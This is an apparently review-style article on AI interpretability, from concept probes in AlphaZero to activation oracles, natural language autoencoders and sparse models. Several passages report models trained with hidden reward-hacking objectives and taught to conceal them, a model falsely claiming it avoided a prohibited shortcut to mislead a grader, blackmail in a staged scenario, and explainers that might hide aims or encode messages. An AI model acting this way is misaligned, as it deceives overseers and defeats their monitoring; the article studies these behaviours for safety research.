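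McGrath and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes for many human chess concepts, using a separate probe for each concept at every layer and at many points in training. Some concepts came from the formulas that another chess program, Stockfish, uses to evaluate positions. The researchers wrote 116 more, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

Many concepts were hard to decode until about step 32,000 of a million training steps, after which the probes improved rapidly. Accuracy usually rose through the first half of the network and then levelled off. Probes on an untrained network or on the board position itself often did poorly, so the trained network had computed something that made these concepts easier to decode.

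The researchers also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position from a few of these concepts. Material, the total value of a player's pieces, and space mattered after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important later, mostly from 32,000 steps. Concepts developed very similarly in a second training run, but the runs did not all settle on the same moves. In one well-known opening, two runs gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%, and two others gave it less than 10%.

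Some concepts became harder to decode as AlphaZero improved. The probes' accuracy for Stockfish's measure of threats rose and then fell, and Stockfish's measure of material became less predictable from the later layers after 100,000 steps. These declines resemble the final fall in Olah's curve, but Stockfish's formulas are simplified versions of human concepts, so a program that evaluates threats better would naturally match them less closely.

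The probes' largest errors support the same conclusion. In all 12 extreme cases where a probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange. Stockfish relies on search to resolve such exchanges, while AlphaZero's network seems to look ahead. However, the probes could not show whether the network uses any of the concepts. Most of the patterns that McGrath and colleagues found in later layers without using human labels remain unexplained.

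### Searching for concepts absent from human games

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such unlabelled concepts and tried to teach them to people. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and represent it as a direction in AlphaZero's activations.

To find a direction, they compare the sequence of moves that AlphaZero prefers with a worse sequence that its search considered. If *z*⁺(*t*) and *z*⁻(*t*) are the network's activations at step *t* of each, they look for a list of weights *v*, most of them zero, such that

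*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) at every step

Suppose an activation has two entries, one for how active White's pieces are and one for material. The preferred sequence passes through (2, 0) and (3, 0), and the worse one stays at (1, 1). The weights (1, 0) satisfy the condition because 2 and 3 are both greater than 1, but the weights (0, 1) do not. The direction is therefore piece activity, which White gains by giving up material. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reverse the inequality.

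The researchers focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since the stronger version might have learned something new there. To find which layers might contain new concepts, they counted the independent directions that activations spanned. In one late layer, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and positions from grandmasters' games spanned 7,857. The board positions themselves spanned almost the same number of directions in both sets, so more varied positions probably don't explain the 5% difference. The count is only a rough proxy for concepts.

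Two filters then removed most of the candidate concepts. The first tested whether a concept was teachable, using an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version on positions involving the concept. The earlier version trained on some of those positions and was tested on others. It improved much more than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

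The second filter tested novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's direction from a limited number of directions taken from human games, and then from the same number taken from AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

If the errors were 0.5 and 0.4, the novelty score would be 0.1. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

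A positive score means that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than human games do, even if only slightly. The score also measures what happens in games, not what players know, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could be mistaken for a new one.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The participants were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, without any name or description of the concepts, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

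| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural move, developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual values, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. Without the pawn's advance, the sacrifice would lose the game.

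In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues admit it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. People may therefore learn to apply a concept before anyone can put it into words.

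These plans combined familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have stronger prior beliefs about which ideas suit a position, while AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. That would make its concepts less alien than the novelty filter might suggest.

The improvement is encouraging but far from conclusive. Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split of 8 to 2 or more uneven, in either direction, would happen about 11% of the time. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and calls it statistically significant. But that standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for a total gain of 11 puzzles spread over the concepts in this way.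 The gain could still be significant at that value, but the evidence is much weaker than the paper's figure implies.

All four grandmasters also received lessons, so there was no untaught group for comparison. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, they may have looked harder for strange moves rather than learned the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players who routinely search for non-obvious ideas. The experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero did use lessons with random positions as a control. A similar test for people would teach each grandmaster half of the concepts and then test them on the full set. If scores rose equally on the concepts they had not studied, the lessons would have taught a general habit.

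The study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn either, because the researchers selected concepts for being teachable.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, so they didn't need a shared language. Hewitt and colleagues argue that researchers usually will need one, and that they should coin new words for machine concepts. They give the example of a neuron that OpenAI found in 2017 and called a "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Calling its concept "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they haven't discovered.

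They also consider the objection that existing words are enough. They accept that a long description might capture any concept, but say it would be hard to use. Someone without the word "house" could describe one each time, but would struggle to form ideas like "houseboat". A useful word also has to leave out detail. A complete record of a network's arithmetic is exact, but nobody could use it to discuss what the network does.

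One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, leaving the rest of the model fixed. In the first experiments, one new word let users control the length of responses and another made responses more varied. A third stood for the model's own concept of a good response, so that people could study what the model produced when a prompt used the word.

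The words for length and variety are a way to teach a model human concepts, which is easier than teaching people a model's concepts. The word for a good response comes closer to that original aim, but as Hewitt and colleagues point out, people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, also asked models to explain their new words. One model said a word trained on incorrect answers meant "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such descriptions, they put them into a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the model's responses changed in the same way.

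Some descriptions led to "machine-only synonyms", words that people see as unrelated but that have similar effects on models. A description can therefore pass the test without helping a human reader. This is direct evidence that models and people can use the same vocabulary differently, but none of the concepts in these experiments is known to be beyond current human knowledge.

### Unlabelled features in models of proteins and genomes

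If a scientific model has learned something that people haven't, inspecting the model could lead to a discovery. Olah calls a network used in this way a microscope. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, people would train it to make predictions and then examine what it had learned, without letting it act in the world.

Most of the findings reported so far match biology that people already knew. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) describes sparse autoencoder features in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, that correlate with known parts of genes, such as exons and introns. Researchers have also found features for binding sites and structural motifs in protein models, which are trained on amino acid sequences.

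*RumiFold* (2026) measures how much remains unlabelled by comparing features with thousands of annotations in Swiss-Prot, a protein database, on 100,000 proteins. Only 13.7% of the features from a model that predicts protein function matched an annotation. That model takes as input the representations of another protein model, ESM-C, and 21.3% of the features from those representations matched. With an untrained dictionary, 1.1% of features matched.

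The unmatched features may not be discoveries. Some may represent known biology that the database omits. Others may combine several known properties or be artefacts of the autoencoder. The researchers also did not add or remove any features to see whether the model uses them.

Automatic labelling can hide the same uncertainty. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 features from a 6-billion-parameter version of ESM-C. AI agents based on GPT-5 had written a biological description of each feature. If an explainer always describes features in existing terms, the number of described features can't show how many are new to biology.

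A convincing case would start with a feature that matches no known annotation. Researchers would use it to predict something about a protein, such as which change would stop it binding to another molecule, and then test the prediction in the laboratory. No such feature seems to have passed this kind of test in published work yet.

### Asking what a system wants

A mismatch in concepts matters most when people ask about a system's aims. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on AI safety, points out that an agent's goals depend on its model of the world. For example, a machine that maximises the number of paperclips must represent paperclips in some way. An agent's ontology is the set of things and categories it uses to represent the world. If its ontology differs from ours, a question about what it wants may have no direct translation.

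People use the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a system represents them separately and pursues only jadeite. If someone asks whether the system's goal is to collect jade, both "yes" and "no" are misleading, and the person has to learn the distinction before the answer makes sense. The distinction is easy to explain here because the two minerals already have names. It would be harder to explain if the system divided human welfare in a way that no existing words describe.

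A system's ontology can also change. The essay describes a hypothetical system that has a safety goal defined in terms of human beings and later stops treating "human being" as a real category. The goal might then no longer constrain the system, even if nobody has altered it. The essay leaves open how serious this problem would be in practice.

A related problem is getting a model to report the information it has when people can't check its answers, which Paul Christiano and colleagues named "eliciting latent knowledge." Training on questions that people can check might produce a direct translator, which reports what the model represents, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe. Both give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so those answers can't show which one the training has produced. Christiano and colleagues add that new concepts might suddenly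 break a working translator.

*Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* connects the chess study to this problem through researcher Collin Burns's argument that methods without human labels should still work on superhuman systems. The chess study gives this some support because it found useful directions without labels. But the researchers couldn't fully describe those directions, and people can't learn a system's aims from a direction they can't describe.

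### Learning the concepts instead

Optimists can reply that people regularly learn new concepts. Hewitt and colleagues note that people coin words such as "doomscrolling" when they need them. The essay's own example of a failed explanation is a modern physicist who brings electronics to the year 500. People then would have struggled to understand, but their descendants learned the physics, so the difficulty came from missing intermediate concepts rather than a permanent limit.

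Many of the concepts needed to discuss a system's aims may also stay familiar. According to the essay, a more advanced system is unlikely to replace everyday concepts such as "dog" or "person", because there may be no better way to pick out the same things. This view is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis. The essay describes divergence as more likely in physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own concepts, and in specialised areas for which people have not yet developed concepts.

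The reply is strongest for concepts just beyond what someone already knows. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because weaker players might not have been able to learn from the same puzzles. If only the best experts in each field can understand a system's concepts, few people will be able to check its reasoning. Even those experts won't catch up with a system that develops concepts faster than they can learn them.

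Chess also makes it unusually easy to check whether someone has learned a concept, because a student can try new positions and compare their answers with AlphaZero's. To test their understanding of a system's aims in the same way, people would have to predict what it does in new situations. The most important situations, such as those where it could escape human control, may be too dangerous to try.

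## Using capable models to interpret other models and themselves

When people can't follow a system's concepts, other AI systems could help. The amount of work is another reason to automate interpretation, since by one estimate, halving the unexplained part of a language model's computation takes thousands of times as many explanations.

### The bootstrapping argument

Growing capability may make networks harder to understand, but it also produces better interpreters. The bootstrapping argument turns this into a procedure that people could repeat with each new model. Every step depends on a premise:

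| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Models get better at explaining networks as they become more capable | Skill at explaining rises at least as fast as networks become harder to explain |
| People examine one model closely enough to trust it as an explainer | Some model is simple enough for people to vouch for and capable enough to be useful |
| The trusted model explains a slightly stronger one | A weaker model can understand a stronger one if the gap is small |
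| People or trusted models check the explanation | Checking is easier than explaining and doesn't rely on the new model's honesty |
| The new model becomes the next trusted explainer | The explanation covers enough to justify trust, and errors don't build up |

Errors build up quickly even if each round is fairly reliable. If each round has a 95% chance of judging a model correctly, the chance that ten rounds are all correct is about 60%. An untrustworthy model that got through would take part in the later checks.

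Hubinger relies on a similar hope in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, where he suggests that an overseer with AI assistance might avoid the final fall in Olah's curve. He considers it plausible that interpretability would keep rising past human level, or at least plateau at a high level. He doesn't say how people would come to trust the assistants.

The same post describes model diffing, which compares two models to find how their concepts differ. This could reduce the work in the third step. If a new model shared 90% of its mechanisms with one that people already understood, the explainer would only have to describe the other 10%.

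### Agents that run experiments

In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced MAIA, an agent that runs experiments on single neurons in vision networks. In the version used for *AnyBottle* (2026), the agent looks at the photographs that most strongly activate a neuron and guesses what they have in common. It then writes short programs that generate new images or edit existing ones, and measures how the neuron responds. If the photographs all show dogs on grass, for example, it can remove the grass. It revises its guess after each experiment and must give a final description after 25 rounds. When GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL, it had only a fixed set of passages and could not look for counterexamples in this way.

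Automated interpretation seems to need a capable model. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran MAIA with GPT-4o instead of the older GPT-4 model it was built on, because GPT-4o was cheaper and performed better. Some other vision-language models could not do the job because they failed to write working code or lost track of the images in long prompts.

In 2025, Anthropic's auditing agents investigated whole language models. In one test, the agent had to work out what was wrong with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had given a hidden objective. The model had learned from invented documents that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, share 52 biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal this. A single investigation found the root cause about 13% of the time, and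 combining findings from many investigations raised this to 42%.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out a weakness in these results. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but they failed with one trained on other text. The agents may have used the autoencoder mainly to search for the incriminating documents, and an auditor would have no such documents to find if nobody had planted the model's aim.

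### Models that read activations

Another approach is to train a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them, which researchers call LatentQA. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wide range of tasks. They put a question to the oracle along with some placeholder tokens, and added an activation *v* from the subject model to the oracle's own activation *h* at each placeholder:

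*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

This gives the added activation, *v*, the same length as the oracle's own activation, *h*. If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 2, the formula multiplies *v* by five before adding it.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about the subject's instructions, classified a text, or predicted the words before or after the activations. Karvonen and colleagues then tested it on versions of the subject that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these played Taboo, giving hints about a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed secret coded instructions, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

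The oracles matched or beat the best competing method on three of four auditing tasks. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used only the model's output did better. One such method was to have the model complete a sentence like "The secret is".

A good answer also doesn't prove that the oracle has found anything in the subject's activations beyond the text the subject was reading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs that text and answers from it. If the text is an angry letter, an oracle could recover a few sentences and correctly say that the writer is angry, without learning how the subject represents anger. The Taboo test is harder to pass this way because the secret word isn't in the text.

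Oracles also need someone to think of the right question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders don't. They work like sparse autoencoders but use ordinary English in place of a dictionary. One copy of the subject model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a description of up to a few hundred words. A second copy, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when this prediction is close to the original activation.

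Training both copies on summaries written by Claude was enough to explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%. Progress was roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain required multiplying the number of steps by about the same factor.

The descriptions have helped explain real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that, well before it replied, the model represented the user as possibly a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data.

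They also gave the method to an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had it investigate a model with the same hidden objective. With the descriptions, the agent could find the root cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The descriptions also improved the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. They did not help agents that could search only the pretraining documents, and those agents often found the invented documents almost immediately. The descriptions also did not significantly increase the number of individual biases the agents found.

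### Whether explainers are keeping up

The first premise of the bootstrapping argument looked weak in 2023. Scores for neuron descriptions rose only slowly as explainer models got stronger, and they fell sharply as subject models got larger. Newer methods look better, but it's still unclear whether the premise holds.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders to describe the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. The one for Opus explained the least variance throughout training, but it did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained known information, such as a user's occupation. The larger model's activations may therefore be harder to describe completely but yield more informative descriptions. The training budgets differed, and the researchers warn against treating the results as a controlled comparison of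 size. A language model given only the original text would also do well on these tests, so Opus's advantage may partly reflect its general skill with language.

Explainers can still work after small changes to the subject. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder can be reused on lightly fine-tuned versions of its subject without retraining, and that reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model tested. Describing the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations recovered the secret word from most of the Taboo models. This form of model diffing detected broader misalignment better than a method that used only outputs, but not as well as the best diffing methods.

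None of these experiments tests the third step, in which a weaker model explains a stronger one. A fine-tuned copy differs from the original but isn't much more capable, and the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it explains. A direct test would pair every size of explainer with every size of subject within one family of models. Bootstrapping would look promising if explainers half the size of their subjects did as well for the largest subjects as for the smallest.

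The compute required may be manageable even if only large explainers work. Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 processor-hours to train an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours, on a newer processor, for one with 70 billion. Suppose a model with ten times as many parameters has ten times as many mechanisms and needs an explainer ten times as large. Explaining it then takes 100 times as much compute. If the model also learned from ten times as much data, its training took 100 times as much compute too, so explaining it takes the same fraction of the training compute as before. That fraction would grow if the number of mechanisms rose faster than the number of parameters.

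### Asking a model about itself

The easiest way to interpret a model is to ask it about itself, provided its reports depend on what is happening inside it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this by inserting a known concept into a model's activations, telling the model that this might have happened, and asking whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to say that it detected a thought and name the right concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, did best, but Opus 4.1 succeeded in only about 20% of trials under the most effective settings.

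Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), offer an explanation of what models can and can't report. They measured how a small change to the residual stream *h* at layer *ℓ* and token *t* affects the last layer's stream at that token and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*)

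Combining *J* with the step that turns the model's final stream into scores gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point. Averaging removes effects that depend on the context. For example, if a direction raises the score of "spider" by 3 in one text and lowers it by 3 in another, its average effect is zero.

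The researchers use "J-space" to mean the part of an activation made up of a few of these directions. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 directions were typically active at once. They never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

The part of a concept's representation inside the J-space made up only 6–7% of its variance, yet it controlled most of what the model could report. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped part of the representation of its choice for the same part of another item's representation in that category. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

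In a variant of Lindsey's test, Sonnet 4.5 named the inserted concept in most trials when the researchers used a J-space direction. It rarely reported the concept when they inserted the part outside J-space, even at several times the strength. The success rate for J-space directions isn't directly comparable with the 20% for Opus 4.1, because the researchers chose directions that make a model likely to say particular words.

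Other experiments confirm that a lot of the computation happens outside the J-space, which the share of variance alone can't establish. When the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it labeled the passage French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Suppressing the most active J-space directions throughout the middle layers barely changed its scores on multiple-choice questions but reduced its accuracy on questions needing two steps of reasoning to nearly zero.

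Self-report may therefore be most useful for deliberate reasoning and least useful for automatic behavior. If a model inserts a security flaw as automatically as it continues a Spanish passage, it may have nothing to report. The method itself also misses concepts that take more than one token to express.

There is some evidence that the J-space becomes more important in larger models. When researchers replaced an unspoken intermediate step, such as changing "spider" to "ant" in a question about leg count, the final answer changed accordingly in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Larger models were also generally better at holding a concept in the J-space on request while copying an unrelated sentence.

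### Reasoning that models write down

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it without special tools. But the text helps only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic edited or cut short models' written reasoning and checked whether the answers changed. On most of their tasks, larger models' answers depended less on the text, which suggests that their written reasoning was less faithful. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning that it was a poorer guide to what the model was doing.

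One possible cause is that stronger models can do more steps internally, so they need to write fewer down. Suppressing the J-space harmed Sonnet 4.5's performance on mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, so writing out steps seems to replace computation that the model would otherwise do internally. Activation readers may recover some of what the written reasoning leaves out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training transcript in which Claude Mythos Preview used a programming shortcut that its instructions prohibited, then added a line claiming it had not. The descriptions of its activations portrayed this as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, but its written output never mentioned a grader.

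### Checking an explainer

Activation readers can produce fluent descriptions that are wrong. When Opus 4.6 read a text about Korean historical records, its verbalizer named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Such false claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly constant during training even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at neighbouring tokens.

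Good reconstruction doesn't rule out such errors. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. An incorrect description can still identify the right candidate. For example, "A speech by Napoleon" might pick out a text about the Duke of Wellington if none of the other 999 texts concerns that period.

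The two halves of an autoencoder may even reinforce this mistake in each other, because both start as copies of the subject. If the verbalizer wrongly mentions a king whenever the text is about his dynasty, the reconstructor can learn that the king's name means the dynasty. Consistent with this, removing false claims harmed reconstruction more when the claims were related to the text.

Using a second explainer model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each misses 10% of harmful mechanisms. If their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. If the second also misses 80% of what the first misses, together they miss 8%, so the second adds little. Models from different developers might share fewer errors, but they often learn from similar text.

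Explainers are safer to use alongside a different kind of evidence. Opus 4.6 once received a false result of 492 from a rigged calculation tool but reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. Explainer descriptions suggested that the model had already computed 491 and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this account.

Intervention tests check whether a description of a model's activations contains information about what the model will do. In one test, Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description mentioned the planned rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The ending changed as intended about half the time. In a more demanding test, they edited a description of a reward for even numbers,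 changing the reward to a penalty. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit never mentioned them. This effect would be unlikely if the description only identified the activation without capturing its meaning.

Researchers can test a description of a model's internal state by checking what it predicts, even when they can't observe that state directly. For example, if a model believes it is being tested, that belief should weaken when the test looks more realistic. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the prompts of 11 tests more realistic, the descriptions mentioned testing as often as before or less often. The descriptions mentioned it more often when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, even on tests where the model never wrote about being tested. These results support using the descriptions to tell whether the belief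 gets stronger or weaker, but they don't establish how strongly the model holds it.

Deliberately misleading explanations are a harder problem, and an explainer built from an untrusted subject model might share that model's aims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a verbalizer may be honest even if its subject isn't, because training rewards it for conveying everything in the activation. But that reward is averaged over ordinary text, so leaving out one rarely active aim would barely reduce it.

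The two copies could also pass information in a code that people can't read. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning. But in some early experiments without the initial training on summaries, the descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

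Researchers can test whether an explainer reveals what its subject conceals by planting secrets in the subject. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds a control in which researchers ask the subject directly, in 32 wordings, for a property such as the native language of an essay's author, and compare its answers with the explainer's descriptions. The explainer adds information only if its descriptions reveal something the answers don't. But a deceptive explainer could reveal planted secrets and still hide its own, especially if it recognised the test. The auditing researchers chose Sonnet 4.6 as their agent partly because it did not know of the published work on the model it was investigating.

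A person who can't follow an explanation of a model's behavior may still be able to check its predictions. For example, if a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, it should behave worse without that suspicion. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes such an experiment on Sonnet 4.5, using a staged scenario in which the model could blackmail an executive. The model normally never did so, but it sometimes threatened blackmail when researchers removed J-space patterns such as "fake" and "fictional".

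Such tests can expose a false claim more easily than an omission. If an explanation leaves out a mechanism that affects one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of including such an input. An explainer could suggest better inputs to test, but an untrusted one might direct people away from the mechanism.

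## Training large models to be interpretable

Even a very capable explainer has to work with the network that training produced, and ordinary training rewards only prediction. The rotated layer of AlexNet showed that a network can predict just as well without most of its readable units. The trends in ordinary models may therefore be due to the training objective as much as to size.

Developers can also ask for clarity, an approach that Barez and colleagues call interpretability by design. They can restrict the network's structure, or add a second term to the quantity that training reduces:

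total loss = prediction error + *λ* × penalty for being hard to read

A larger *λ* puts more weight on clarity, which usually makes the model's predictions worse. Suppose a readable model needs twice as much compute as an ordinary one to predict equally well. Developers might accept that if the factor is still two for a model a thousand times larger, but if it has risen to 200, the most capable models will stay unreadable.

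Some choices could affect how easy a model is to understand with few downsides, such as how attention heads share keys and values, or whether a vision model also learns from people's similarity judgements. The methods below have larger downsides.

### Making neurons compete

*Softmax Linear Units* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, changed the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's summed input into its output. The new function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input *x* by its share of an exponential total:

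output(*i*) = *x*(*i*) × exp(*x*(*i*)) / [exp(*x*(1)) + exp(*x*(2)) + …]

In a layer of four neurons, a feature that gives one neuron an input of 4 and the others 0 produces an output of about 3.8. A feature of the same length that gives all four neurons an input of 2 produces an output of 0.5 on each, a total length of only 1. This difference pushes training toward giving important features their own neurons.

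SoLU made more neurons interpretable, but Elhage and colleagues suspected that it also made other features even harder to interpret. A test that samples only neurons would miss this second effect.

### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead restricted the connections between neurons. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept until, in the sparsest models, about one in 1,000 remained. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

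The researchers measured interpretability by the size of the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a program removed as many parts of the model as it could while keeping the error below a target, fixing each removed part at its average activation. The researchers then counted the nonzero weights connecting the remaining parts. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

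The circuit for closing a string needs only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Suppose it classifies a list as nested when the average exceeds 0.15. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, so the list is correctly classified as nested, but two among 40 give 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model and ordinary models of similar capability make this mistake. The explanation therefore predicted behaviour that the researchers had not used to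 find it.

### What width buys and what sparsity costs

For a model of fixed size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. But when Gao and colleagues widened a model without changing its number of nonzero weights, its predictions improved and its circuits shrank.

This supports the idea that concepts separate when a network has more room. Doubling a layer's width quadruples the number of entries in its weight matrices, but if the number of nonzero weights stays the same, each neuron has half as many connections on average. Ordinary models don't grow this way, because their number of nonzero weights increases with width. Keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is an unsolved problem, according to Gao and colleagues.

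Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Some of that compute is wasted, for example on neurons that have stopped responding to any input, and better methods could avoid this waste. Gao and colleagues still think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and hope instead to reach about the level of GPT-3. The range of 100 to 1,000 doesn't show whether the multiple grows with scale, but needing even 100 times the compute would rule out the method for the largest models.

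A sparse model might still help explain an ordinary one. The researchers trained sparse models alongside an ordinary model, with linear maps called bridges translating between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. A similar edit for colons had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest training bridged models on narrow but important subjects, such as deception, which would take fewer resources than explaining everything.

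A small circuit can still have parts that are hard to understand. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. The bracket circuit's six main channels had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task.

A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), is more encouraging. It tested whether single weights could be explained in OpenAI's sparse model and in a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, with Pythia-70M as another dense comparison. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, unlike those in the dense models. These models are all small, so the study is stronger evidence that the method works at this size than that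 it will work at scale.

### A layer of named concepts

The company Guide Labs makes the strongest claim that clarity can be cheap in large models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, left the transformer itself mostly alone and added a concept layer just before the step that scores possible output tokens. It splits the transformer's final activation *h* into three parts:

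*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

The known part, *k*, is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 named concepts. The unknown part, *u*, is a similar sum over about 101,000 directions that the model learns without labels. The residual, *ε*, is what the other two parts leave out. Because the scoring step is linear, a token's score is the sum of contributions from the three parts. If "goal" scores 9, for example, a "football" concept might contribute 2, unknown concepts 6 and the residual 1.

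The names came from an automated system that tagged millions of documents, merged the tags into concepts, and labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text. A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not where. Training therefore combines the predicted probabilities *p* for the passage's tokens:

*P*(concept in passage) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × …

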